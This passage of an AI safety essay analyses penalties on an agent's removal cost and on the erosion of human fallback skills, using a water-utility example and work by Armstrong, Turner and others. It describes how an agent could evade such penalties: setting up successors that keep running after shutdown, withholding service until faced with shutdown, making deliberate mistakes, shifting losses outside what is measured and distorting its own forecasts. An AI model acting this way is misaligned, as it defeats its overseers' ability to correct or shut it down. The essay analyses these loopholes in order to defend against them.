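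### Penalizing only erosion

The designer could instead leave the benefit out of the penalty:

score = V_on − λ × max(0, erosion)

At λ = 2, E scores 160, A 130, D 125, idling 100, B 70 and C 10. Step 2 of the objection fails here because erosion doesn't count the loss of anything people would have lacked without the agent. The dialysis machine would receive no penalty, since its patient would have died without it.

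*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proves that a heavy enough penalty in the style of attainable utility preservation always makes the agent choose the default action if every other action incurs some penalty. An erosion penalty doesn't meet that condition. A, D and E incur no penalty, so E scores higher than idling at any penalty weight.

Any weight λ above zero rules out B and C, because policy A delivers the same service without eroding people's abilities. The size of λ matters only when the agent can deliver more by eroding those abilities than it can without eroding them.

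The formula also gives no credit for negative erosion. If the penalty could fall below zero, D would gain 40 at λ = 2 and beat E by 165 to 160, so the agent would again give up a lot of service to teach people slightly more. With the penalty cut off at zero, the agent prefers lasting transfers only when people have lost ability. If nobody has, tuning the pumps adds 10 to the score and writing the manual adds 6. If erosion has already reached 30, the manual also removes 6 points of erosion, which lowers the penalty by 12. The manual then adds 18 in total, so the agent writes it.

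### Skills that people want to give up

People often give up a skill because they have found a better use for their time. Suppose the operators under policy A spend part of each week practicing how to run the plant by hand, and the managers want to cut the drills and have them repair leaks instead. That would raise V_on from 130 to 150 and lower V_off from 100 to 85. With an erosion penalty at λ = 2, the agent's score would fall from 130 to 150 − 30 = 120, so it would have a reason to talk the managers out of a sensible decision.

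People gain 20 from cutting the drills if they keep the agent and lose 15 if they stop it, so the cut is worthwhile unless the chance of a shutdown is above about 57%. Few utilities would expect a shutdown to be that likely. The penalty would therefore hold them to a standard of self-reliance that they don't want and that does them more harm than good.

This objection applies only to skills that people give up because they have the agent. If the operators would have dropped the drills anyway, the never-deployed level falls too, so there is no erosion. If they replace an old skill with a new one that is equally useful in a shutdown, the fallback level doesn't fall.

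In those cases people may also choose badly. The managers save money now, while the households bear the loss later. Students who practiced with AI were too optimistic about what they had learned, and operators may likewise overestimate how well they would cope. Under policy B nobody makes a decision, because the operators leave one at a time. So the penalty could protect people from a gradual loss that nobody chose, but it would also get in the way of some losses that people chose for good reasons. Lowering λ below about 1.33 would let the managers cut the drills, but it would also weaken the deterrent against everything else.

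### Work that people can't take over

Humans cannot take over some of the work an agent can do. Suppose the town has grown up a hillside, and the agent can supply the new houses by running the whole network at a pressure that needs correcting several times a second, which no amount of training would let operators do. With the agent running, people get 220. If it stops, the operators have to close off the hillside and repair damaged pipes in the old town, and people get 60. Erosion is 40, so at λ = 2 this policy scores 140, which is lower than the score for E, the policy that supplies only the old town.

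As in the earlier case of the burst main, doing nothing isn't a safe baseline here. Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem in environments that react strongly to ordinary actions such as moving. The agent does nothing unless the penalty's weight is very small, and a penalty with so little weight may not prevent harm. An agent that predicts consequences in more detail is more prone to this problem because it foresees more changes from each action.

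An erosion penalty is less likely to paralyze an agent, since most of those changes don't affect how well people would manage without it. It can also give the agent a reason to make a shutdown less harmful. Suppose the agent could install automatic valves that seal off the hillside and protect the old pipes when the agent shuts down. If this reduced V_on from 220 to 210 but raised the fallback level from 60 to 90, the score at λ = 2 would be 190, well above E's 160. People could then get through a shutdown safely, even though they still couldn't do the agent's job.

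Some work has no such backup. A surgical robot may be halfway through an operation that no surgeon in the building can finish. The designer then has to choose between forbidding the work and accepting the loss.

### What impact penalties have cost in experiments

No published experiment measures how much useful work a penalty on removal cost or erosion would prevent. The closest evidence comes from penalties on side effects, where the loss of performance depends mainly on whether the agent needs to take the penalized actions.

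Penalties that treat good and bad changes alike are the most likely to discourage useful work, which was Krakovna and colleagues' reservation about penalizing gains as well as losses. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant. It earns reward for production and loses reward for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. If one reaction released a small amount of mostly toxic waste and another released a larger amount of harmless oxygen, the AI would choose the toxic one. Changing λ doesn't help, because a high weight would make the AI shut the plant down and a low one would leave the risk of toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do so for free.

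A more careful measure can interfere much less with useful work. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns reward for building gray cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green cells don't affect its reward, but the agent can easily destroy them along the way, and the researchers counted this damage as a side effect.

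The grid has billions of possible states, far too many for the methods that worked in earlier grid worlds. The researchers therefore let the agent explore at random, trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. They then trained the agent on its task while slowly raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

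| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build gray cells among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

In a separate test of different settings on the first task, the standard version earned 98% of the reward with just over half of the side effects. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. On every task, the agent with this penalty earned less reward than the one with attainable utility preservation, and it usually earned nothing where yellow cells appeared at random.

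It is odd that the penalty raised the reward the agent earned from its task. The SafeLife paper had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of the best possible policies but not of the ones agents actually learn, and they suggest that the penalty happened to guide the agent toward better play. If so, an agent skilled enough to need no guidance might perform somewhat worse with the penalty.

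A more recent test, *RLVP* (2026), rewarded a small language-model agent for completing tasks on a computer terminal and penalized it for harmful actions along the way. The penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold. The agent succeeded on 9.7% of tasks with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. But it failed most tasks even without the penalty, so it had little performance to lose. On simpler tasks in the same paper, where the penalty enforced rules such as checking a precondition before acting, the agent almost stopped breaking the rules and still completed most tasks.

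In both studies the agent could do its job without the penalized behavior. SafeLife's green cells are like the manuals at the water plant in that the agent doesn't need to destroy them. The results therefore suggest that an agent could avoid the erosion in policies B and C without doing its job much worse. They don't support the same conclusion about the hillside, where the agent can't provide the service without lowering the fallback level.

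### Choosing the penalty weight

Designers usually find the penalty weight λ by trial and error, starting so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe because a designer might lower the weight a million times with no effect, and the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues add that a fixed step size could miss the safe range every time. Naiff and Goel point out that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the agent can foresee long-term effects that they can't. A utility whose operators will all retire in eight years would be in this position.

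A designer who tries every possible weight for an erosion penalty can still miss the best option. Suppose the agent could also supply only half of the hillside, at a lower pressure.

| Policy | V_on | Erosion | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: old town only | 160 | 0 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Half of the hillside | 180 | 20 | 160 | 150 | 140 |
| Whole hillside | 220 | 40 | 180 | 160 | 140 |

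As λ falls from 2, E scores highest until λ reaches 1.5, and below that, supplying the whole hillside does. Supplying half of it never scores highest, so the town can't get that compromise by adjusting λ. The half-sized project gains 1 point of service for each point of erosion and the full one gains 1.5, so any λ low enough for the half-sized project to beat E gives the full one an even higher score.

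A badly chosen penalty weight does less damage if the task reward has an upper bound that the agent can easily approach. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the reward bounded in this way, but they set no maximum for the penalty.

The water example shows why the bound matters and why it has to be easy to reach. People's fallback level can't fall below zero, so erosion can't exceed 100, and at λ = 2 the penalty can't exceed 200. A policy worth 400 that left people with nothing after a shutdown would score 200 and beat E. If the designer caps the task reward at 160, that policy scores −40 and supplying the whole hillside scores 80. E reaches the cap with no erosion, so the agent gains nothing from erosion, and the choice of λ hardly matters as long as it is above zero.

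The protection would be weaker if the agent couldn't reach the cap so easily. With a cap of 220, supplying the whole hillside would again beat E at any λ below 1.5. But a low cap gives the agent no reason to do better than 160, even if it could do so without harming anyone's ability to cope. A cap therefore also discourages some useful work, though only exceptional service.

### A fixed floor or an approved allowance

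Carey and Everitt's caution condition sets a minimum fallback level, which avoids having to choose λ. If that minimum is the never-deployed level, the agent picks E, whatever it could offer on the hillside. Krakovna and colleagues consider constraints too inflexible as a general safeguard against side effects. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible can never make an omelette, however much people want one, because it would have to break eggs.

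A penalty can sometimes have the same effect as a floor. Lindner and colleagues explain that a penalty can stand in for a constraint, with λ set so that an agent chooses the same policy under either. In the hillside example, any λ above 1.5 has the same result as a floor at 100. But a floor at 80 would allow 20 points of erosion and select the half-sized project, which no value of λ would select.

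Nayebi gives a different reason to distrust a single sum of reward and penalty. He considers agents that can tamper with their reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest normal reward. He proves that no single reward function can make such agents meet all five of a standard set of corrigibility conditions across the class of problems he studies. His own design ranks safety above the task. If a designer ranked avoiding erosion above the task, the agent would choose E, as it does with the floor. When every available policy causes some erosion, the ranking selects the policy that causes the least, while the floor permits none.

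Designers can also rank the task first. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), Saisubramanian and colleagues let an agent give up a limited amount of task performance, called slack, to reduce side effects. With a slack of 40 in the hillside example, the agent could consider anything worth at least 180 and would choose the half-sized project. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses this order, so that an agent pursues its own objective only among actions that are acceptable to whoever they affect. The reversed order seems safer for limiting removal cost, because slack is measured from the agent's best option. If the agent found an even more valuable option that made people dependent on it, every safe policy could fall outside the slack.

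All these rules fix the acceptable loss in advance. The designer could instead let overseers approve particular losses, and penalize the agent only for erosion beyond the approved amount:

score = V_on − λ × max(0, erosion − allowance)

With an allowance of 20 and λ at 3, E scores 160, half of the hillside 180 and the whole of it 160.

| Rule | Choice in the hillside example | What somebody has to decide |
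|---|---|---|
| Penalty with λ above 1.5 | E | How much service justifies a point of erosion |
| Penalty with λ below 1.5 | Whole hillside | The same |
| Floor at the never-deployed level | E | The lowest acceptable fallback level |
| Task first, with a slack of 40 | Half of the hillside | How much service to give up for safety |
| Allowance of 20, with λ above 2 | Half of the hillside | Which losses to accept |

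Several proposals contain parts of this idea. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is high, especially if the task reward and the penalty conflict. They cite a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an agent asks a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change. Naiff and Goel compare impact with financial risk, and suggest that an agent should consider only actions on the *efficient frontier*. An action is on the frontier if no alternative offers more value with the same impact or less. At the water utility, such an agent would never propose B or C. It would present E and the two hillside projects to the overseers, who could then decide how much impact to accept for more value.

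Armstrong and Levinstein argue for exempting wanted effects because people can't list every harm an AI might do but often know exactly what good they want from it. In their simplest scheme, the penalty ignores the content of one message from the AI. They warn that the message may still be dangerous. An allowance for erosion would have the same weakness if it specified only an amount. The agent could use up its 20 points by making a hospital's supply depend on it. Overseers should therefore approve a specific loss, such as the hillside going dry in a shutdown, and keep the penalty on everything else.

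Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's schemes would suit skills that people want to give up. They imagine an AI that gives stock market advice, whose owners will announce that the advice was good if their fortune grows tenfold within a year. The penalty compares the world with the AI to a world without it in which the owners made the same announcement, so the AI isn't penalized for the wealth. A utility could likewise compare its position with a never-deployed world in which the managers had also cut the drills. The never-deployed level would then fall to 85 and the erosion would disappear. Armstrong and Levinstein want the exempted result to be reasonably likely even without the AI. Managers would be reasonably likely to cut some drills without the agent, but they couldn't supply a hillside that only the agent can supply.

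Approval has its own problems. Overseers would have to set the allowance as a total, because ten separate approvals of 5 points each would lower the fallback level from 100 to 50. The agent would also have to ask before its accumulated effect passed the allowance, because a loss of 0.04 a day would never seem large enough to discuss. And withdrawing an approval wouldn't return the fallback level to 100 if the town had already built houses on the hillside.

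The people who would bear a loss should be the ones who approve it. At the water utility, that means the households rather than the managers. Even the households might approve too much, because they would benefit immediately but bear the loss only if they ever had to switch the agent off.

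## How an agent could have a low measured cost and still be hard to remove

An agent can incur almost no penalty even though people can't do without it. This is harder to notice than a penalty that discourages useful work, because people can see when the service gets worse. Some causes of this problem affect every impact penalty, while others arise only when the designer penalizes removal cost or erosion.

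### Successors that keep running

Suppose the water utility's operators have gradually left, as under policy B, and the agent hands control of the pumps to a second AI system that it has set up. If people then switch off the original agent, the second system keeps the water flowing.

| What people switch off | V_on | V_off | Removal cost | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original agent only | 130 | 130 | 0 | −30 |
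| The original and its successor | 130 | 70 | 60 | 30 |

Once an agent has set up a successor, people can shut down the original at no cost, but doing so has no effect because the successor carries on. The successor may also have inherited any fault in the original's goals. A penalty on the original's removal cost would encourage it to set up a successor, since at λ = 0.5 policy B scores 100 without one and 130 with one.

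In 2020 Armstrong described a similar loophole in attainable utility preservation (AUP). In his example, a robot earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain squares that would let the robot teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which requires teleporting. Moving toward or away from a teleporter changes how soon the robot could reach the red button, so AUP penalizes both. The robot therefore zigzags down the corridor, staying two moves from the nearest teleporter and never using one.

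If the robot can build another robot, it can get around the penalty in four steps:

1. It stays two moves from a teleporter while it builds, so its own attainable utility doesn't change.
2. It programs the new robot to help or hinder it just enough to keep its prospects the same if it ever heads for the red button.
3. It switches the new robot on and does nothing from then on. The stepwise penalty compares its behavior with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero.
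4. The new robot goes straight to a teleporter and from there to the blue button.

In his summary of this work, *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than a penalty on its own abilities would allow, but not weaker. He thinks this undermines AUP, which tries to limit the agent's power, more than relative reachability, which tries to keep its options open. Naiff and Goel add that the trick works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent, because otherwise the subagent's actions count as its own. The penalty therefore favors subagents that the original agent can't call back, which is a problem if people may want to shut everything down.

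Turner argued in 2018 that AUP would penalize an agent for switching on a successor, in proportion to the successor's expected impact. Armstrong's robot avoids that penalty. In 2020 Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task and penalizing only increases in its ability to do that task. A subagent that held this ability constant would also prevent the agent from doing its task any better, so the agent would seem to have no reason to build one.

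Armstrong replied that the agent could program the subagent to waste a turn if it was finished on time, but not if it was finished a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn would then be worth the same, so neither would incur a penalty. Turner largely accepted the point. But several earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be fixable, and he said he would be surprised if this one proved fatal.

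Turner's changes concern the agent's power. A successor can defeat a penalty on erosion more simply, by helping people whenever the original agent is off. During a trial shutdown, for example, it could keep the water pressure steady while the operators believed they were managing without help.

Carey and Everitt address this by defining shutdown as complete only when the agent and all its subagents have stopped. An agent that sets up a successor it can't stop therefore violates obedience, even if it is willing to stop itself. Caution must also hold with the successor off, so the relevant fallback level at the water utility is 70.

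This definition isn't enough if the designer uses the stepwise baseline and considers only an immediate shutdown. On the day the agent sets up its successor, the operators are still there, so stopping both systems would do no harm and the agent receives no penalty. The agent then does nothing for two years, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes, while the successor lets the operators leave. The designer can fix this by comparing people's position with what it would have been if the agent had never been deployed, or by forecasting the effect of stopping both systems after the successor has run for two years.

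The designer also has to decide what counts as a subagent. Armstrong observes that a subagent needn't have a mind and could be as simple as a boulder the agent has set rolling. Naiff and Goel note that an agent could persuade a person to do its work instead. For removal cost, the designer can avoid some of these questions by listing whatever people would have to stop to be rid of the agent's work. A software successor needs accounts, passwords and computing time, which a utility can log. The list would still miss a successor that the agent had hidden on somebody else's machines.

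### Holding back

An agent can lower its removal cost by being less useful. In the earlier scoring examples, a heavy penalty on the whole cost could make idling the best choice. An idle agent wastes money but is easy to remove. But an agent that holds back a benefit it could provide later could be much harder to remove than its record suggests.

Suppose the water agent could deliver policy E's service, worth 160, but delivers policy A's, worth 130. Every audit finds a removal cost of 30. An inspection then reveals a fault that lowers the value of keeping the agent by 40. At the current service, keeping it is worth 90 and stopping it is worth 100, so the overseer decides to stop it. The agent then offers policy E's service, which would make keeping it worth 120, and the overseer decides to keep it.

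Accepting the offer is reasonable if it is honest, but it comes from an agent that people have just found to be faulty and that held back 30 points of service until it faced shutdown. Overseers could decide in advance to count only benefits that the agent has already delivered. A designer can also remove the motive for holding back by penalizing erosion alone, or by keeping the weight on removal cost low enough that the agent still gains from providing better service.

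Penalizing erosion creates a different reason to be unhelpful, because people learn from an agent's failures. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models an organization whose staff build skill when they work on cases the AI would get wrong, and lose it when they leave cases to the AI. The share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant is:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from working on cases where it fails, and γ is how fast their skill fades when they don't do the work. A better AI leaves people with fewer chances to learn, so they have to work on a larger share of cases. If φ and γ are equal, that share is 67% when the AI fails half the time, 91% when it fails one time in ten, and 99% when it fails one time in a hundred.

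In this model, an agent could reduce erosion by making mistakes on purpose. It would have no incentive to do this if people learned as much from checking a correct answer as from dealing with a wrong one, because the required share would then be 50% at any failure rate. But *The Institutional Window* cites evidence that checking an AI's suggestions can make judgment worse. In one experiment, inexperienced readers' correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

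A deliberate mistake gives operators practice but disrupts the town's water supply. The agent could avoid the disruption by openly handing them the same job as a drill. An agent rewarded for good service should therefore prefer drills, if the managers allow them. If they don't, mistakes may be its only way to keep the operators in practice. The designer could let the agent hand over a fixed share of routine jobs without asking, and penalize errors more heavily than the loss of skill they prevent.

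### Losses outside the measure

Any incomplete penalty can encourage an agent to move harm to wherever the penalty doesn't apply. Suppose the water agent must cut training either in the town, which lowers the fallback level by 20, or in the villages, which lowers it by 30. If the designer measures only the town's losses, the cut in the town incurs a penalty of 40 at λ = 2 and the cut in the villages incurs none. The agent chooses the villages, which leaves people as a whole worse off than a cut in the town would have.

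An agent can also move losses into the future. Under policy B, service was assumed to return to 10 a month six months after a shutdown. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organizations often expect human ability to return once they remove an AI system, but may find they lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how, and confidence in human decisions. The table shows what happens if service recovers only to 8.

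| Period after shutdown | Erosion with full recovery | Erosion with recovery to 8 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Ten months | 30 | 38 |
| Ten years | 30 | 258 |

A designer who measured only the first ten months would see little difference between the two outcomes. An agent that saved money by letting the last unwritten know-how disappear would be penalized for only 8 more points of erosion, even though the true loss over ten years would be 228 points larger.

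Penalties on ordinary side effects have the same flaw, but with removal cost, the people whose losses aren't counted may also be able to block the shutdown. Suppose the agent gives a chemical supplier a ten-year contract that ends if the utility switches the agent off. Households would lose nothing, so the measured cost is zero, but the supplier has a good reason to take the utility to court. To know how hard the agent is to remove, a designer has to add up the losses and also record who would lose from a shutdown and what they could do to prevent it.

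The agent can also distort the comparison used to measure erosion. Suppose the utility estimates the never-deployed level from a similar plant that has never used an agent. If the agent hires away that plant's best operators, service there gets worse, and the agent's own plant appears to have suffered less erosion. If the training college closes because the agent has made its graduates unnecessary, both plants decline and the estimate may show no erosion.

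No list of tests will cover every person, job and year. Auditors can partly address this by waiting until the agent has acted and then choosing at random what to test. If they might ask the operators in any village to do any job with the agent off, the agent can't tell in advance which human skills it can safely neglect. But auditors can draw only from the jobs and places they have thought of, and they can't test today how well people would cope in eight years.

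### Dependence on many agents at once

Suppose 1,000 interchangeable agents schedule a country's freight, one at each of 1,000 firms. Any 700 of them could do all the work. Freight is worth 1,000 a year with the agents and would have been worth 800 if they had never been deployed. If all the agents were removed now, the remaining human dispatchers could deliver freight worth only 300 a year. Once only 700 agents are left, each further removal costs the country 1 a year.

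| Agents removed | Value of freight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 500 | 800 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

Each agent has a removal cost of zero because people can replace any one of them tomorrow. Its measured erosion is also zero, because if nobody had deployed it, the other 999 would be doing its work. The thousand figures add up to zero, but people can't give up using agents altogether, because the country would lose 700 by switching them all off, and 500 of that is erosion.

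People might need to remove all the agents if the agents shared a fault. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for managing dependence on one supplier, gives the usual advice, which is to connect to AI models through an interface that lets an organization switch providers. This lowers the cost of removing any one provider, and so lowers each provider's measured cost, but it doesn't help people who have to remove them all.

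Penalizing agents individually can still work if the damage is gradual. The designer would have to calculate each agent's effect on the fallback level as if all 1,000 agents were off. Suppose each agent's presence leads its firm to let go of dispatchers who would have contributed 0.5 to that level. Each agent is then penalized for a loss of 0.5, and these losses add up to the full 500. An agent that persuades its firm to keep those dispatchers avoids its penalty, so each agent has the right incentive even though none controls the total.

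The penalty fails when the damage depends on a threshold. Suppose instead that the whole 500 depends on one college, which trains new dispatchers and will close if fewer than 400 firms hire its graduates. All 1,000 agents have advised their firms to stop hiring. If one agent changed its advice, one firm would hire graduates instead of none, and the college would still close. No agent changes the outcome on its own, so none is charged. The designer could divide the 500 equally and charge each agent 0.5, but each agent would incur that charge whatever it did, so it would have no reason to change its advice.

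If all 1,000 agents are copies of one model, their developer can avoid this problem by assessing the model's policy as a whole. A version that recommended hiring graduates would keep the college open in every forecast, so it would score better. But if five competing developers have 200 copies each and only one changes its model, 200 firms hire graduates and the college still closes. At least two developers have to act together to keep it open, and each would prefer that two others bear the expense. A hiring rule for every firm, or a public subsidy for the college, would address the problem more directly than a term in any agent's reward.

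Other impact penalties also have trouble with harms that many agents cause together, such as pollution. A penalty on removal cost is especially vulnerable because an agent's measured cost falls when other agents can replace it, so the more agents people rely on, the easier each one appears to remove.

### Dependence that people and markets create

The freight agents gave the advice that closed the college, but dependence can also grow when agents do nothing except work well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without any AI seeking power. They think these systems have served human interests partly because those systems needed human workers, and that this need will fade as machines become better and cheaper.

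They describe several pressures to replace people with AI. Companies that insist on close human oversight would probably lose business to companies that don't. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also face taxes and labor rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. And once people expect a task to be automated, they have less reason to learn it, which makes automation more likely.

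This last pressure can keep measured erosion low even when people depend on the agent. Suppose young people stop training as water operators because they expect AI to take over, and this would have happened whether or not the utility bought its agent. The never-deployed level falls to 70, the same as the fallback level under policy B. Erosion is now zero, but the removal cost is still 60. Since the agent didn't cause the loss, a penalty on ordinary side effects should not count it, but a penalty meant to keep the agent removable fails if it leaves the loss out.

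The designer could instead compare the fallback level with the level in a world where nobody had developed AI that could do the operators' jobs. The never-deployed level would then be 100 and erosion would be 30, and the agent could reduce its penalty by training recruits. But the agent would also incur a penalty for a trend it may be unable to reverse, which would again give it a motive to interfere with people's choices. Competition also limits this approach. If two contractors bid to run the plant and only one has an agent that spends money to keep operators in practice, the utility may choose the other contractor's cheaper bid.

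Kulveit and colleagues write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this kind of disempowerment. But a penalty on the agent can be combined with other measures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transitions. These are mostly the responsibility of whoever deploys the agent, and they lower the removal cost regardless of why it rose.

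According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, a fallback that an organization has documented but not resourced is not a control. Human oversight counts as a control only if the organization has the staff to take over, those staff can still work without the AI, and they practice often enough to keep that ability. If the organization has abandoned the manual process or let it decay, the fallback does not really exist. The framework treats this as a serious finding in itself and recommends planning an exit from any dependence that can't have a fallback.

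*The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to have a fallback for interruptions to their AI. They would owe the people they serve a defined minimum of service, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or maintain the water supply. The article finds no such duty in existing continuity law or AI legislation. The EU's AI Act, for example, mentions backup plans only as something that redundancy "may" include. The article also proposes that the supervising authority have its own fallback, so that it can act without relying on the systems it may order people to stop.

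At the water utility, such a duty would set a minimum level of monthly service after a shutdown. If the minimum were 6 a month, the utility would violate it under policy B, which delivers 5 a month at first, and under C, which delivers 4. This would be a violation whether the agent, the managers or the labor market had caused the decline. The duty would apply equally to every firm that wanted the contract, so the careful bidder would no longer be at a disadvantage.

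The duty would need political support, which could weaken as dependence on AI grew. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing economic power to influence policy and public opinion. Montana's bill lost its fallback requirement before it became law, when few utilities could have depended heavily on AI.

### Whether a trained agent cares about the penalty

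So far we have assumed that the agent acts to maximize its task reward minus the penalty. This is true of the planning agents in the grid worlds, which computed the score of each plan and chose the best. It may not be true of an agent trained by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the agent to make rewarded behavior more likely.

Turner came to see this assumption as a mistake in his own work. He argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that a trained agent won't necessarily pursue reward for its own sake. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that is always the only red object in view, training favors agents that seek red objects as much as those that seek the goal or the reward. Turner later added a warning to his AUP posts that treating reward functions as goals can badly distort people's understanding of how AI works.

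The same could happen with a penalty on erosion. Suppose that in training, the operators kept their skills whenever the agent held a drill on Monday and lost them whenever it didn't. The agent might learn either to value people's independence or to hold drills on Mondays, and both would earn the same score. At a plant where temporary staff worked the Monday shift, an agent that had learned the Monday habit would keep holding drills while the permanent operators forgot how to run the plant.

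Turner limited the argument mainly to certain common training methods, and has since qualified it. In 2025 he wrote that he hadn't understood how training on large amounts of text would allow a language model to think about reward early in its reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts. He considers the question empirical.

Recent evidence suggests that some models do learn to seek reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that changed the models' beliefs about what a grader would reward, then tested them in cases where the grader's supposed preferences conflicted with what users or developers wanted. The models generally became more likely to side with the grader during reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained an open model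 to exploit flaws in its reward, its average shift toward the grader's preferences rose from 33% to 86%.

An agent that seeks reward would respond to the penalty as the grader calculates it, so it would have an incentive to use the loopholes described above. It might also distort its own forecasts. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent that judges its impact with its own model of the world has an incentive to change that model until its impact looks low. They consider this problem as important as choosing a baseline or a deviation measure, and found little research on it. An agent that doesn't seek reward lacks these incentives, but it may have learned only habits that happened to keep the penalty low in training.

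These problems affect every penalty in a reward, but they are harder to detect when the penalty is for removal cost. People can see immediately that an agent has broken a vase, but an agent that has learned the wrong habit about operators' skills may appear safe until somebody tries to switch it off. Testing a trained agent in unfamiliar plants, with different staff and schedules, would expose some of these habits before anyone relied on the agent.

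A designer can also apply the penalty outside the agent, by having a separate program estimate how each proposed action would change the fallback level and block actions that lower it too far. The agent's motives would then matter less, although an agent that wanted an action approved could still look for versions that the program misjudged. Turner made a similar suggestion in 2024. He wrote that work on low impact had not yet mattered for advanced AI, but that AUP might one day help train language-model agents to check with people before taking high-impact actions. He added that simply asking them to check might be enough.
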